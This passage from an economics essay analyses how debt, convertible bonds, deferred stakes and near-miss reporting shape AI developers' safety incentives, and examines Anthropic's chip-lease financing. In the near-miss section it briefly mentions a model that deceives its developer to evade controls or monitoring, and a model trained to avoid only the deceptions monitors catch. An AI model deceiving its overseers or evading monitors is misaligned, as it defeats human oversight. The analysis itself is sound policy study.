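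If the developer switches plans, the lenders now lose only about 3 instead of 30. This makes the convertible much easier to price for investors who do not know how much risk the developer is taking. Dorion and colleagues credit this point to work by Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz.

Green's argument also works better with a smaller debt, because shareholders then have something to lose. If the face value is 60 and lenders can still convert into two-thirds of the firm, shareholders get 20 or 40 under the careful plan, for an average of 30. The fast plan, with success worth 170, would give them only about 28, so they choose the careful plan. The bond is worth 70 to investors. With ordinary debt, the developer could raise only 30 before shareholders preferred the fast plan. The bond also preserves some of the reward for effort, since the founder would earn 2 from extra work, compared with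 1.2 if the developer had raised the 70 by selling shares.

The table gives the average value of the original owners' shares under each arrangement, before any damages.

| Claims sold to investors | Careful plan | Fast plan, success worth 200 | Fast plan, success worth 170 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 110 | 95 |
| 80% of the shares | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Debt of 80 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Debt of 80, convertible into two-thirds of the firm | 20 | 33 | 28 |
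| Debt of 60, convertible into two-thirds of the firm | 30 | 33 | 28 |

No convertible bond would make the shareholders strictly prefer the careful plan if success were worth 200. Suppose the bondholders can convert into a fraction k of the firm. The shareholders get at most 1 − k of its value, so the careful plan is worth at most 100(1 − k) to them. The fast plan gives them 200(1 − k) half the time, for an expected value of 100(1 − k). A cap on shareholders' returns, like the one OpenAI adopted, could take away more of the gain from success than a convertible bond does.

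In Green's model, the firm chooses between two projects, one riskier than the other, and the bond's designer can set terms to suit those projects. For an AI developer, the designer would have to estimate what success is worth before choosing the face value and the conversion share, which is hard when profits are so difficult to forecast.

Later theorists found other limits, several of which Dorion and colleagues describe. Green's result does not necessarily hold when a firm makes decisions over several periods, and convertibles work less well if investors can trade derivatives on the firm's assets. In *Convertible Debt And Investment Incentives*, Harikumar, Kadapakkam and Singer (1994) found that when a covenant tightly restricts dividends, convertible debt discourages bad risky investments but can lead firms to pass up good ones. In their model, a convertible with a looser dividend covenant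 maximises the firm's value. But a looser covenant would let the developer pay out cash that accident victims might later need.

### Choosing both effort and risk

A real developer chooses both how hard to work and how much risk to take, and the best contract depends on what it gives up in making those choices. Hellwig (2009), in *A reconsideration of the Jensen-Meckling model of outside finance*, shows that an entrepreneur who makes both choices and lacks sufficient funds cannot reach the ideal outcome. If the firm's returns reveal enough about the entrepreneur's behaviour, the best contract mixes debt and equity, but the risk of failure is still higher than in the ideal case.

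In the main model of Hébert's *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (2018), debt minimises the combined losses from low effort and excessive risk, even though debt creates the incentive to gamble in Jensen and Meckling's account. The variance of the payments to investors measures these losses, and debt has the lowest variance of any limited-liability security with the same average value.

An entrepreneur wants to shift probability from outcomes in which investors receive a lot to outcomes in which they receive little. A security that paid the same amount in every outcome would not distort the entrepreneur's choices. Limited liability rules this out when the firm may earn too little to pay, but debt comes as close as possible. Under the careful plan, debt of 80 always pays 80, while 80% of the shares pays either 64 or 96.

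This result depends on how much it costs the entrepreneur to change the odds. Hébert uses a class of cost functions called divergences, which measure how far the chosen odds are from some baseline. Small changes cost little, larger ones cost increasingly more, and ruling out an outcome altogether has an infinite cost. In other models Hébert considers, a mixture of debt and equity is optimal and debt alone is approximately optimal.

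The running example violates this assumption because the developer can switch to a very different set of outcomes for free. With debt of 80 and success worth 170, the developer would reject the fast plan only if switching cost it more than 25, but skipping a month of safety tests is more likely to save money. Hébert's case for debt is more convincing for a company that adjusts its risk gradually than for one deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

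*Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2026) allows for the possibility that riskier results are easier to achieve, as they might be for a company that finds a breakthrough easier than steady progress. Krähmer finds that many different securities can then produce the same best achievable result, so the theory does not single out debt. In the cases Krähmer solves where a conflict of interest distorts the entrepreneur's choice, returns are lower overall, not simply more spread out.

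In Krähmer's model, the entrepreneur also saves money by taking risks, which benefits society because nobody else is harmed. Krähmer acknowledges that this conclusion might change if the risks affected society more widely, as an AI accident clearly could.

### When investors do not know the options

All of these models assume that investors know which actions the entrepreneur could take, even if they cannot see which one it takes. This is a strong assumption for frontier AI, where a developer may discover a new training method or a new use for its models after raising the money. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks which contract an investor should choose if it knows only some of the available actions. Carroll's investor judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could give. The best contract is then linear, which means the entrepreneur gets a fixed share of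 whatever the firm earns.

To see why, suppose investors know about the careful plan, which is worth 100 on average and requires effort that costs the developer 4. If the developer keeps 20% of the shares, the careful plan gives it 20 − 4 = 16. The developer will choose a plan investors don't know about only if it expects at least 16 from that plan too. Its shares must then be worth at least 16 on average, and since investors hold four times as many, their shares must be worth at least 64.

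A fifth of the shares is also the best amount for the developer to keep in this case. If the known plan has average value m and costs c, Carroll shows that the best share for the developer is √(c/m) and that the investors' guarantee is (√m − √c)². Here, these are 20% and 64. When investors know about several plans, they should base the contract on the one with the highest guarantee.

Debt of 80 also gives the developer 16 from the careful plan, but it guarantees the lenders far less. If the developer finds a costless plan that has a 13.3% chance of earning 200 and otherwise earns nothing, it still expects 16, while the lenders expect only about 11. If the best outcome were worth 1,000, a 1.7% chance of it would be enough to attract the developer, and the lenders would expect about 1.4. Debt therefore protects investors badly when a technology has an enormous upside and investors can't list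 the ways the developer might pursue it.

Carroll's result requires limited liability and risk-neutrality, which are reasonable assumptions for many professional investors in AI. It also requires that the developer cannot gain too much personally from actions that are bad for investors. In the example, investors could not guarantee themselves any payoff if the developer might have an option that gives it private benefits worth 96 or more. Founders who want the fame or power of building the most capable AI may come closer to violating this condition than most entrepreneurs.

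The guarantee covers only the investors' money, so it does not rule out the fast plan when success is worth 200. Carroll shows that the contract can also depend on measures other than output if they reveal something about the cost of producing it. An AI contract might therefore include a count of safety incidents. But in the model, investors care only about their own returns, so they would have no reason to give incidents the weight that outsiders would want.

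### Do indebted firms take more risk?

The evidence on whether debt makes firms take more risk is mixed. *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) surveys empirical studies of non-financial firms. About a third found that firms with more debt took more risk, a third found the opposite, and a third found a U-shaped relationship, in which risk falls and then rises as debt increases.

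Berg and Heider also find a U-shaped relationship between debt and risk in their own data from 2010 to 2019, for listed American firms and for listed and private European ones. They measured risk by how much a firm's return on assets varied, and compared its debt with its industry's average. Firms with a medium amount of debt were about half as risky as those with a lot or a little. This is a correlation, and safer firms may find it easier to borrow. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the prediction that more debt always means more risk.

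Chief financial officers also showed little concern about risk-shifting in two large surveys. Dorion and colleagues, who cite the surveys, suggest this is because most of the firms were far from financial distress, which is when shareholders have the most to gain from gambling.

Their estimates support this explanation. They used option-pricing formulas to calculate how much shareholders would gain from a 5% increase in the volatility of the firm's assets, for American firms with convertible debt between 1984 and 2010. The gain averaged nearly 2% of the value of the shares, but exceeded 25% for 1% of the firms. Without the convertibles, the average would have been 2.6%. They also cite a 2008 study by Assaf Eisdorfer that found evidence of actual risk-shifting among distressed firms.

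Dorion and colleagues also found that firms with stronger incentives to shift risk were more likely to issue convertible debt, and that firms became less risky after issuing it. This is decent evidence that Green's argument has some practical relevance. But firms choose when to issue convertibles, so other changes in the business could explain part of the drop in risk. An earlier study by Craig Lewis and colleagues, covering convertibles issued between 1979 and 1990, found that the issuing firms' total risk rose.

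Borrowers may be strongly tempted to shift risk onto lenders even when little risk-shifting is visible, because lenders may already limit it through covenants, short-term loans or refusing to lend once a firm has too much debt. Firms with very little equity and very large loans are rare, as Jensen and Meckling would predict. Managers may also avoid gambles because a failure would damage their careers.

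Berg and Heider suggest that a firm may also limit its risk-taking to keep its borrowing cheap. In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and short-term debt of 70. It can play safe or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 20, and it will face the same choice again in the next period. If it gambles and loses, its assets fall to 80, which would leave its shares worth 10. But new lenders expect it to gamble again and charge for the risk of a costly bankruptcy, which reduces the value of the shares to 5. If it gambles and wins, the shares are worth 50. The first gamble therefore gives shareholders an average of 27.5, while playing safe gives them 30.

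This effect disappears for a firm that already has so much debt that lenders expect it to gamble anyway. It also depends on the firm needing to borrow again, so a single long-term loan would not restrain the firm in the same way.

An AI developer with a promising future might behave carefully for similar reasons, but only if that future were worth a lot. Suppose the developer in the running example owes 80 and would lose its future business whenever the fast plan did not succeed, which happens half the time. If success is worth 200, the future business would have to be worth at least 80 to shareholders to offset their gain of 40 from the fast plan. It would have to be worth about 27 with the convertible debt of 80, and 20 with no debt. If the debt-free developer would lose its future business only after an accident, that business would have to be worth 200, the same amount as any other penalty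 that applies only after accidents.

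## Contracts that let a firm grow only while it avoids accidents

The prospect of valuable future business gives a developer a reason to be careful, but that reason may be too weak. A contract can strengthen it by promising the people in charge more pay, and permission to expand, for as long as the firm avoids accidents. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best such contract for a firm that faces rare but large losses, such as a refinery explosion.

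### The promised balance

In the model, an agent runs a firm of size X for a principal, who could be a financier, an insurer or society at large. The firm earns a steady profit but occasionally suffers a loss of XC, where C is the loss per unit of size. The agent has no money to pay for the loss, so the principal pays. The agent can take care to prevent losses or shirk, and nobody else can tell which. Shirking is worth XB a year to the agent and raises the average number of losses per year from λ to λ + Δλ.

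The agent's reward is a promise of future pay. Let W be the value of everything the agent can still expect to receive, which works like the balance of an account that the agent cannot yet draw on. Each loss reduces this balance by an amount H. Over a year, shirking would gain the agent XB and cost an extra ΔλH in expected cuts, so the agent takes care only if

H ≥ Xb, where b = B/Δλ.

The cut therefore has to be larger if the firm is larger, if care is more of a burden, or if shirking adds only slightly to the risk. The harm a loss does affects only whether care is worth having, not the size of the cut. Care is worth having when the expected harm it prevents, ΔλC, is greater than its burden, B.

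The best contract makes the smallest cut that deters shirking, Xb. A larger cut would bring the firm closer to the point where it has to give up profitable business. Since the agent always takes care under this contract, every loss is bad luck. The contract still imposes the cut after a loss, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to take care.

### Why the firm shrinks, and why growth waits

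Limited liability means that the balance cannot fall below zero, so an agent with a balance of less than Xb does not have enough to lose. If the balance W was below 2Xb before a loss, taking away Xb leaves too little to deter shirking in future. The principal then has to shrink the firm, which reduces the benefit of shirking in the same proportion. The principal shrinks it no more than necessary, to a fraction (W − Xb)/Xb of its former size.

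Growth, by contrast, makes shirking more attractive. Unless investment is very cheap, the contract allows it only after the firm has gone long enough without losses for the balance to be high enough relative to the firm's size. The agent receives no pay until the balance is higher still. Investment comes first because delaying pay costs less while the firm is growing. A loss stops the pay immediately, and further losses stop the investment.

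The evidence for the model is indirect. Biais and colleagues cite Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that venture capitalists often make new funding conditional on financial and non-financial milestones. The model also predicts that large firms grow faster than small ones, but on average they grow more slowly.

### When a low balance invites a gamble

An AI developer may be more tempted to gamble than to be lazy. *Risking Other People's Money* (DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, 2014) studies a manager who can do either. Gambling raises short-term profits but exposes the firm to a small chance of disaster.

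Suppose a project earns either 100 or nothing, and the manager will work properly only if success pays them 10 more than an ordinary failure. The manager can secretly take a gamble that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points but adds a 5% chance of disaster, after which they get nothing. If the manager earns 10 for success and nothing otherwise, the gamble raises their average pay by 1 and puts none of it at risk.

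To prevent the gamble, investors have to pay the manager 20 even for an ordinary failure, so that the manager has something to lose in a disaster. They must then pay 30 for success to keep the manager working. If the chance of disaster were 1% instead of 5%, these payments would rise to 100 and 110, which is more than the project could ever earn. Investors might then prefer to let the manager gamble, even if doing so loses money on average. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels reach a related conclusion in *Risk-Taking & Optimal Contracts*, that an agent will gamble if rewards rise more and more steeply with results.

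When the relationship lasts for many periods, the manager gambles whenever their promised balance is less than the yearly gain from gambling divided by the yearly chance of disaster. In an example from DeMarzo and colleagues, the gamble earns 2 a year and has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, so the manager gambles if the balance is below 40, in a firm worth at most 100. The optimal contract defers pay for longer, which helps keep the balance above 40. But it also has to cut the balance after poor results to prevent shirking, so a manager whose results have been poor for long enough will gamble even under this contract.

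If a firm stays the same size after an accident, cutting its managers' pay as punishment may leave them with so little to lose that they take more risk.

Investors can deter the gamble much more cheaply if the same disaster tests many firms at once. A building's survival in an earthquake is evidence that the builder did not cut corners, whereas an oil company without a spill may just have been lucky. In the example with a 1% chance of disaster, investors could deter the gamble at an average cost of 1 by promising the manager 100 if the disaster happened and the firm survived it. DeMarzo and colleagues suggest paying the bonus through options that gain value when vulnerable competitors collapse, though they note that this would reward managers for bringing competitors down. An AI developer might earn such a bonus if its safeguards withstood an attack that defeated most others, but an accident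 caused by a single developer's model is more like an oil spill.

### A training limit tied to a deferred stake

Neither group of economists proposes a contract for AI developers, but Biais and colleagues' model is easy to apply to the running example. The following scheme is only an illustration.

Suppose that the developer's founders own a tenth of its shares and choose between the careful plan and the fast plan every year. Before damages, the fast plan earns the shareholders an extra 10, of which the founders get 1, but it raises the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. (Assume that a careful developer can also have an accident, but too rarely to affect the figures.) For the founders to choose the careful plan, they must stand to lose at least 1/0.05 = 20 after an accident, which is twice what their shares are worth under that plan.

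A regulator therefore sets up a deferred stake of 50 for the founders and limits the computing power the developer can use for training. At the current scale, the developer can expand only while the stake is above 40, and the founders receive cash only when it reaches 60. Both thresholds rise and fall with the scale. The table shows what happens if the developer has two accidents in quick succession and a third two years later, with the stake earning 10% interest a year in between.

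| Accident | Stake before | Cut | Stake after | Permitted training scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100%, but no expansion |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Third | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10% |

Investors would not write this contract themselves, since the careful plan costs the shareholders 10 a year. The other shareholders would also have a reason to undermine the scheme, because they gain 9 a year from the fast plan and could use some of it to compensate the founders for any cuts. To prevent this, the regulator would have to ban such payments or put all the shareholders' money at stake, in which case the stake would need to be at least 200.

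The regulator might also fail to enforce the limit, because halving the developer's training after a second accident would waste profitable capacity. The developer could argue that it had been careful but unlucky, which would be true if the contract had worked as intended. Biais and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that both sides can commit to the contract.

### What a clean record shows

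A long period without accidents is weak evidence of care when accidents are rare. If the fast plan carries a 5% chance of an accident each year, a developer on it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting through ten years without one. Someone who initially thought the two plans equally likely should still see a 37% chance that the developer is on the fast plan after ten years without an accident.

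The stake can deter founders from choosing the fast plan even if nobody can tell from the firm's record which plan they chose, but the regulator has to know how large the stake must be. If the fast plan added only half a percentage point to the yearly risk, the founders would need to have 200 at stake instead of 20. Ten years without an accident would do little to show which stake was needed.

A clean record can also create false confidence. *Dynamics of Innovation and Risk* (Biais, Rochet and Woolley, 2015) models a new industry in which people gradually learn how likely a bad shock is. Confidence grows while nothing goes wrong, which eventually attracts managers who take little care, so a longer boom leads to larger losses when a shock comes. A developer whose training limit rises after each clean year might similarly be at its largest when it has its first accident.

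That first accident could be too large for any later penalty to matter. The threat of losing the stake might still deter the developer from risking it, because the size of the cut needed for deterrence does not depend on the size of the harm. But shrinking the developer afterwards would not help the victims. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) also points out that a big enough catastrophe could leave no functioning legal system to impose a penalty.

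### Hiding accidents

In the model of Biais and colleagues, everyone can see when a loss occurs. But the founders in the illustration would lose 20 by reporting an accident, so they might try to hide it. If outsiders would discover a hidden accident with probability p, the penalty for hiding it has to be at least 20/p. Even taking the founders' whole stake of 50 would be enough only if p were at least 40%. The regulator could encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for accidents that the developer reports, but the founders would then have less reason to prevent accidents.

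*Inducing Environmental Disclosures* (Wang, Sun and de Véricourt, 2016) studies a firm that alone knows whether an environmental hazard has occurred. According to an ESMT Berlin account of the research, even a short delay in disclosing the hazard can benefit the firm because it postpones any penalty.

Firms exploit gaps in reporting rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes US state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

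### Near misses as a more frequent signal

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, happen much more often than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Basing the contract on more frequent signals, such as near misses, would make it much cheaper. Suppose the fast plan causes an average of one near miss a year, and 20 for every accident, while the careful plan causes almost none. Cutting the founders' stake by 1 after each near miss would deter the fast plan, whereas a contract based on accidents needs a cut of 20 after each one. A developer on the fast plan would also have less than a one in 20,000 chance of going ten years without a near miss.

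Weil similarly proposes that courts could award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that might easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive an extra $20 million. A court or a regulator would have to estimate the 0.2% probability, which Weil acknowledges is a formidable challenge.

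These penalties work only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate the warning signs while doing little about the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train its model to avoid the small deceptions its monitors catch but leave it just as likely to attempt a large one. Weil (2024) also accepts, in *The limits of liability*, that some catastrophic risks may produce no warning signs.

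Near misses are also easier to hide than accidents, since they have no victims to complain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. The EU AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents that cause actual harm. California's SB 53 mostly does the same, but it also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. A contract that relied on these legal reports would therefore overlook most near misses.

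The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal incident reports. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but Wei and Heim report that safety researchers also agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. They and others often cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. A similar programme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so protection from punishment does not guarantee that firms will take part.

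A contract that cut the founders' stake after every near miss would give them a reason to stop reporting near misses. The regulator could instead cut the stake only when someone else discovered a near miss the developer had not reported. This would encourage honest reports, but founders who chose the fast plan and reported every near miss would lose nothing until the first accident.

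## The notes that pay for Anthropic's leased chips

Frontier AI is actually financed quite differently from these schemes. In June 2026, investors led by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend about $35 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs with Broadcom, and Anthropic has committed to lease them for five years. The vehicle owes the money, so the debt is not on Anthropic's balance sheet, as The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) noted while the arrangers were still looking for investors. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, pieced the details together from four other companies' filings.

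### Who lent the money

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the vehicle can borrow $34.5 billion in three layers. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, gave a total of about $36 billion shortly before the deal closed, with a slightly larger A2 layer. Dong Jing (2026), in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, used Bloomberg's reporting to identify some of the buyers and the vehicle's owner, Atlas SP, an arm of Apollo.

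| Claim on the vehicle | Amount | Return | Main holders | Broadcom's support |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Apollo's insurer Athene and other institutions | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Institutional investors | No |
| Shares | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP | No |

The A1 and A2 notes are senior to the B notes. The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, so the lenders never have much money at stake that isn't backed by chips they could seize.

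Google supports the debt on the data-centre buildings but does not guarantee these notes. Five data-centre projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build space for Fluidstack, which will supply it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

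### If Anthropic stops paying

In its quarterly report, Broadcom (2026) puts its maximum exposure on the chip leases at $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the senior noteholders, and Broadcom pays them any shortfall, up to its limit.

The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the losses would be divided at different resale prices if the vehicle had borrowed the full amount and repaid none of it. It excludes interest and any money recovered from Anthropic.

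| Resale value of the racks | Atlas SP's loss | B noteholders' loss | Broadcom's payment | A1 and A2 noteholders' loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

Atlas SP and the B noteholders take the first losses, but together they can absorb only $5.3 billion. Broadcom would bear most of any large loss. Its exposure should usually be smaller than the table shows, because it grows only as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

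If the chips lose value, the lenders are not hurt as long as Anthropic keeps paying. Anthropic would be overpaying for outdated chips, and Atlas SP would own chips that are worth less at the end of the lease. The lenders worry that the chips could lose value just when Anthropic defaults. A glut of computing power, for instance, could reduce both Anthropic's income and the price of used racks.

If an AI accident led a government to order Anthropic to stop running its models, Anthropic would presumably still owe the rent. It had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could probably keep paying for this lease for years, at its shareholders' expense, unless damages or other bills used up the money. If it did default, the lenders' losses would depend on which developers the order covered. Other developers might want the racks if the order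 covered only Anthropic. If it covered every frontier developer, the racks would have few buyers, and the outcome could be close to the bottom row of the table.

Broadcom would also lose chip sales after an order like that, and semiconductors bring in about two-thirds of its revenue. The senior noteholders are therefore still somewhat exposed to an accident that shuts down the whole industry, since it would weaken their guarantor. The exposure is small for now, because Broadcom's operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, it could generate the full $29 billion in under nine months.

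The lease could reduce what accident victims recover from Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that some defaults could make much of what it owes on its leases due at once. Victims would then have to share Anthropic's assets with a very large creditor. They also could not seize the leased chips, which belong to the vehicle. Being unable to seize the chips doesn't hurt victims if Anthropic keeps the cash it would otherwise have spent on them, but it does if Anthropic spends that cash on something a court can't sell, such as a failed training run.

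### The lease in the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example leases its chips from a vehicle that has borrowed 60, of which 50 is senior debt guaranteed by the chip supplier and 10 is junior debt. The developer owes rent of 60. If it defaults, the vehicle can resell the chips for 15, but they are worthless at the end of a completed lease.

Under the careful plan, the firm is always worth at least 80, so it pays in full. When the fast plan doesn't succeed, the firm can pay only 20, and the vehicle recovers 35 in total. The supplier then pays the senior lenders the missing 15, and the junior lenders get nothing. The table gives average payoffs before any damages.

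| Party | Careful plan | Fast plan | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer's shareholders | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Senior lenders | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Junior lenders | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Supplier, from its guarantee | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The senior lenders provide most of the money and don't care which plan the developer chooses. The supplier does care, but it also sells chips, so it would prefer the fast plan too if a successful developer's new orders would earn it more than 15 in profit.

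After an accident, the developer would still owe the vehicle 45 in rent. If that claim ranked equally with the victims' claim for 400, the victims would recover about 18 of the developer's remaining 20.

### Who is paid to watch safety

Probably nobody is paid under the chip notes to look for safety violations at Anthropic. Published accounts of the notes describe payments, collateral and who covers a shortfall, but none mentions a covenant on safety incidents, licences or model releases. The arrangers sold the notes privately, so the agreements may contain terms that nobody has reported. Dina mentions that failures of performance, as well as missed payments, could make Anthropic's lease obligations due early. If the lease required Anthropic to obey the law, a serious safety violation might count. That would give Anthropic a reason to avoid violations, but nobody would be paid to look for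 them.

Theory gives little reason to expect a safety covenant here. Owners accept covenants to overcome lenders' mistrust, and Broadcom's guarantee removes most of that mistrust for 87% of the notes. Holders of those notes mainly need to know whether Broadcom can pay, and investigating how Anthropic tests its models would cost them money for almost no benefit. Anthropic's lenders, unlike its directors, also have no duty even to weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The directors have that duty because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains.

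The B noteholders have a stronger reason to investigate, since they could lose everything. They earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 noteholders. If they expected to recover nothing after a default, the difference would compensate them for an extra risk of about 2.5% a year.

If better safety testing cut the yearly risk of default by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth about $4.5 million a year to the B noteholders, enough to pay a small team of evaluators. But each noteholder would rather someone else paid. Their interest rate is also fixed, so unlike a risk-priced premium, it does not reward Anthropic for becoming more careful after the deal closes. The $4.5 million also leaves out harm to outsiders, which is almost all of what is at stake. If the same testing cut the yearly chance of an accident costing outsiders $1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $1 billion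 a year to them.

Broadcom has more to lose than any of the lenders, but it also gains the most from selling chips. Suppose it makes a 20% profit on $34.5 billion of racks, or about $7 billion. (Its semiconductor division reported an operating margin of 62% in the spring of 2026, but complete racks may well earn less.) Even without future orders, Broadcom would then come out ahead on average unless the chance of losing the full $29 billion was greater than about one in four. So its guarantee gives it a reason to avoid a customer that is likely to fail, but little reason to turn away one with a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

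Broadcom's guarantee can reassure lenders much as a retained junior claim does in DeMarzo and Duffie's model. But Broadcom knows more about the chips than about Anthropic's models, so its willingness to cover a shortfall is decent evidence that the racks will hold some of their value and very weak evidence that the models are safe.

Broadcom may soon share in Anthropic's success as well. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create potential conflicts of interest, but the concern it states is about its own access to computing power. Outsiders have a different reason to worry, because Broadcom, like the holders of the convertible bond in the earlier example, would lose less from a risky plan and so have less reason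 to object to one.

Meta arranged a similar deal without relying on a supplier. It protected investors against a fall in the value of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and according to Dong, the bonds traded at about the same level as Meta's own debt. Because Meta develops AI models itself, this protection leaves more of the cost of a failure with the company that could prevent it. But Meta's lenders have no more reason to check its safety practices than Anthropic's lenders have to check Anthropic's.

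### Do fixed payments hurry releases?

The chip notes cover only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. They include $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPUs, according to Dina, and Smalera adds more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business and $1.25 billion a month to xAI until May 2029. Spread evenly over their terms, these three commitments would cost about $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

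InterCapital, an investment firm, describes this as a race between revenue that depends on customers' use of the models and a computing bill fixed by contract. The safety concern is that a developer in such a race will release a model before finishing its tests.

Fixed payments alone don't make an early release more attractive, because the developer owes them whether or not it releases the model. With or without them, a month's delay costs it a month of sales. The payments matter when a delay could leave the developer unable to pay, or force it to raise money on bad terms. A developer that has 100 in cash and owes 60 can lose 5 in sales and still pay. If it has only 62, the same loss leaves it 3 short, and its owners could lose the company.

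Anthropic currently looks more like the first of these developers. Suppose that holding back a model for a quarter cut its revenue by 20%, or about $3.4 billion, while its costs stayed the same. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter, an 11% margin, so the delay would have turned this into a loss of about $1.5 billion. That would look bad just before a stock-market listing, but the lost revenue is less than 3% of Anthropic's cash. The pressure could grow as more of the $800 billion comes due. Smalera reports that Anthropic warned investors that it might not stay profitable because of these payments.

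OpenAI seems to have had less room for delay, at least in early 2026. Smalera cites a report that OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion and its operating margin around −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. None of this shows that either company has released a model early to pay its bills, and the broader evidence on debt and risk-taking is too mixed to settle the question.

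### Do cautious lenders slow the building?

Debt could also make AI development safer if lenders were reluctant to fund it, and there are some signs that they are. Investors wanted 8.5% for the notes without Broadcom's support, and the debt on Lake Mariner pays 7.75% even with Google's support.

But Epoch AI makes a good case that financing probably won't be the main limit on computing power in the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the building programme, and lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion for it. They committed much of this before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

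Supplier guarantees explain part of this. If the A2 notes had paid the same 8.5% as the B notes, they would have cost another $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this gap in interest rates as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 noteholders also get paid first. Even $660 million is only about 1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue, so higher interest rates alone would probably not have stopped the project. The guarantee may have mattered more by attracting lenders who would otherwise not have lent to Anthropic at any reasonable rate. Investors provided only $4.5 billion of the chip debt, the B notes, without the guarantee.

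Later deals are larger and use the same design. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second vehicle that will lease chips to Anthropic from 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior debt, Blackstone has committed to the junior debt, and Broadcom is supporting the value of the chips up to the amount of the senior debt. The companies did not disclose that amount, according to Yang Chen's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*, but earlier reports mentioned $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. If the $42 billion figure is right, Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic could reach about $71 billion.

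Broadcom was also reportedly planning $30 billion of debt for OpenAI. In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI, partly by helping customers finance its chips. As suppliers guarantee more of this debt, their lenders and shareholders have more reason to ask what could make several developers default at once. A regulator could give them still more reason by requiring suppliers to hold capital against their guarantees, but this would make chips more expensive for careful and reckless developers alike.

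## Capped profits at OpenAI and founder control at Anthropic

The lenders and suppliers in the chip deals have little reason to slow a developer down, so restraint may have to come from its owners and directors. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, while Anthropic gives its investors limited say in company decisions.

### OpenAI's profit cap

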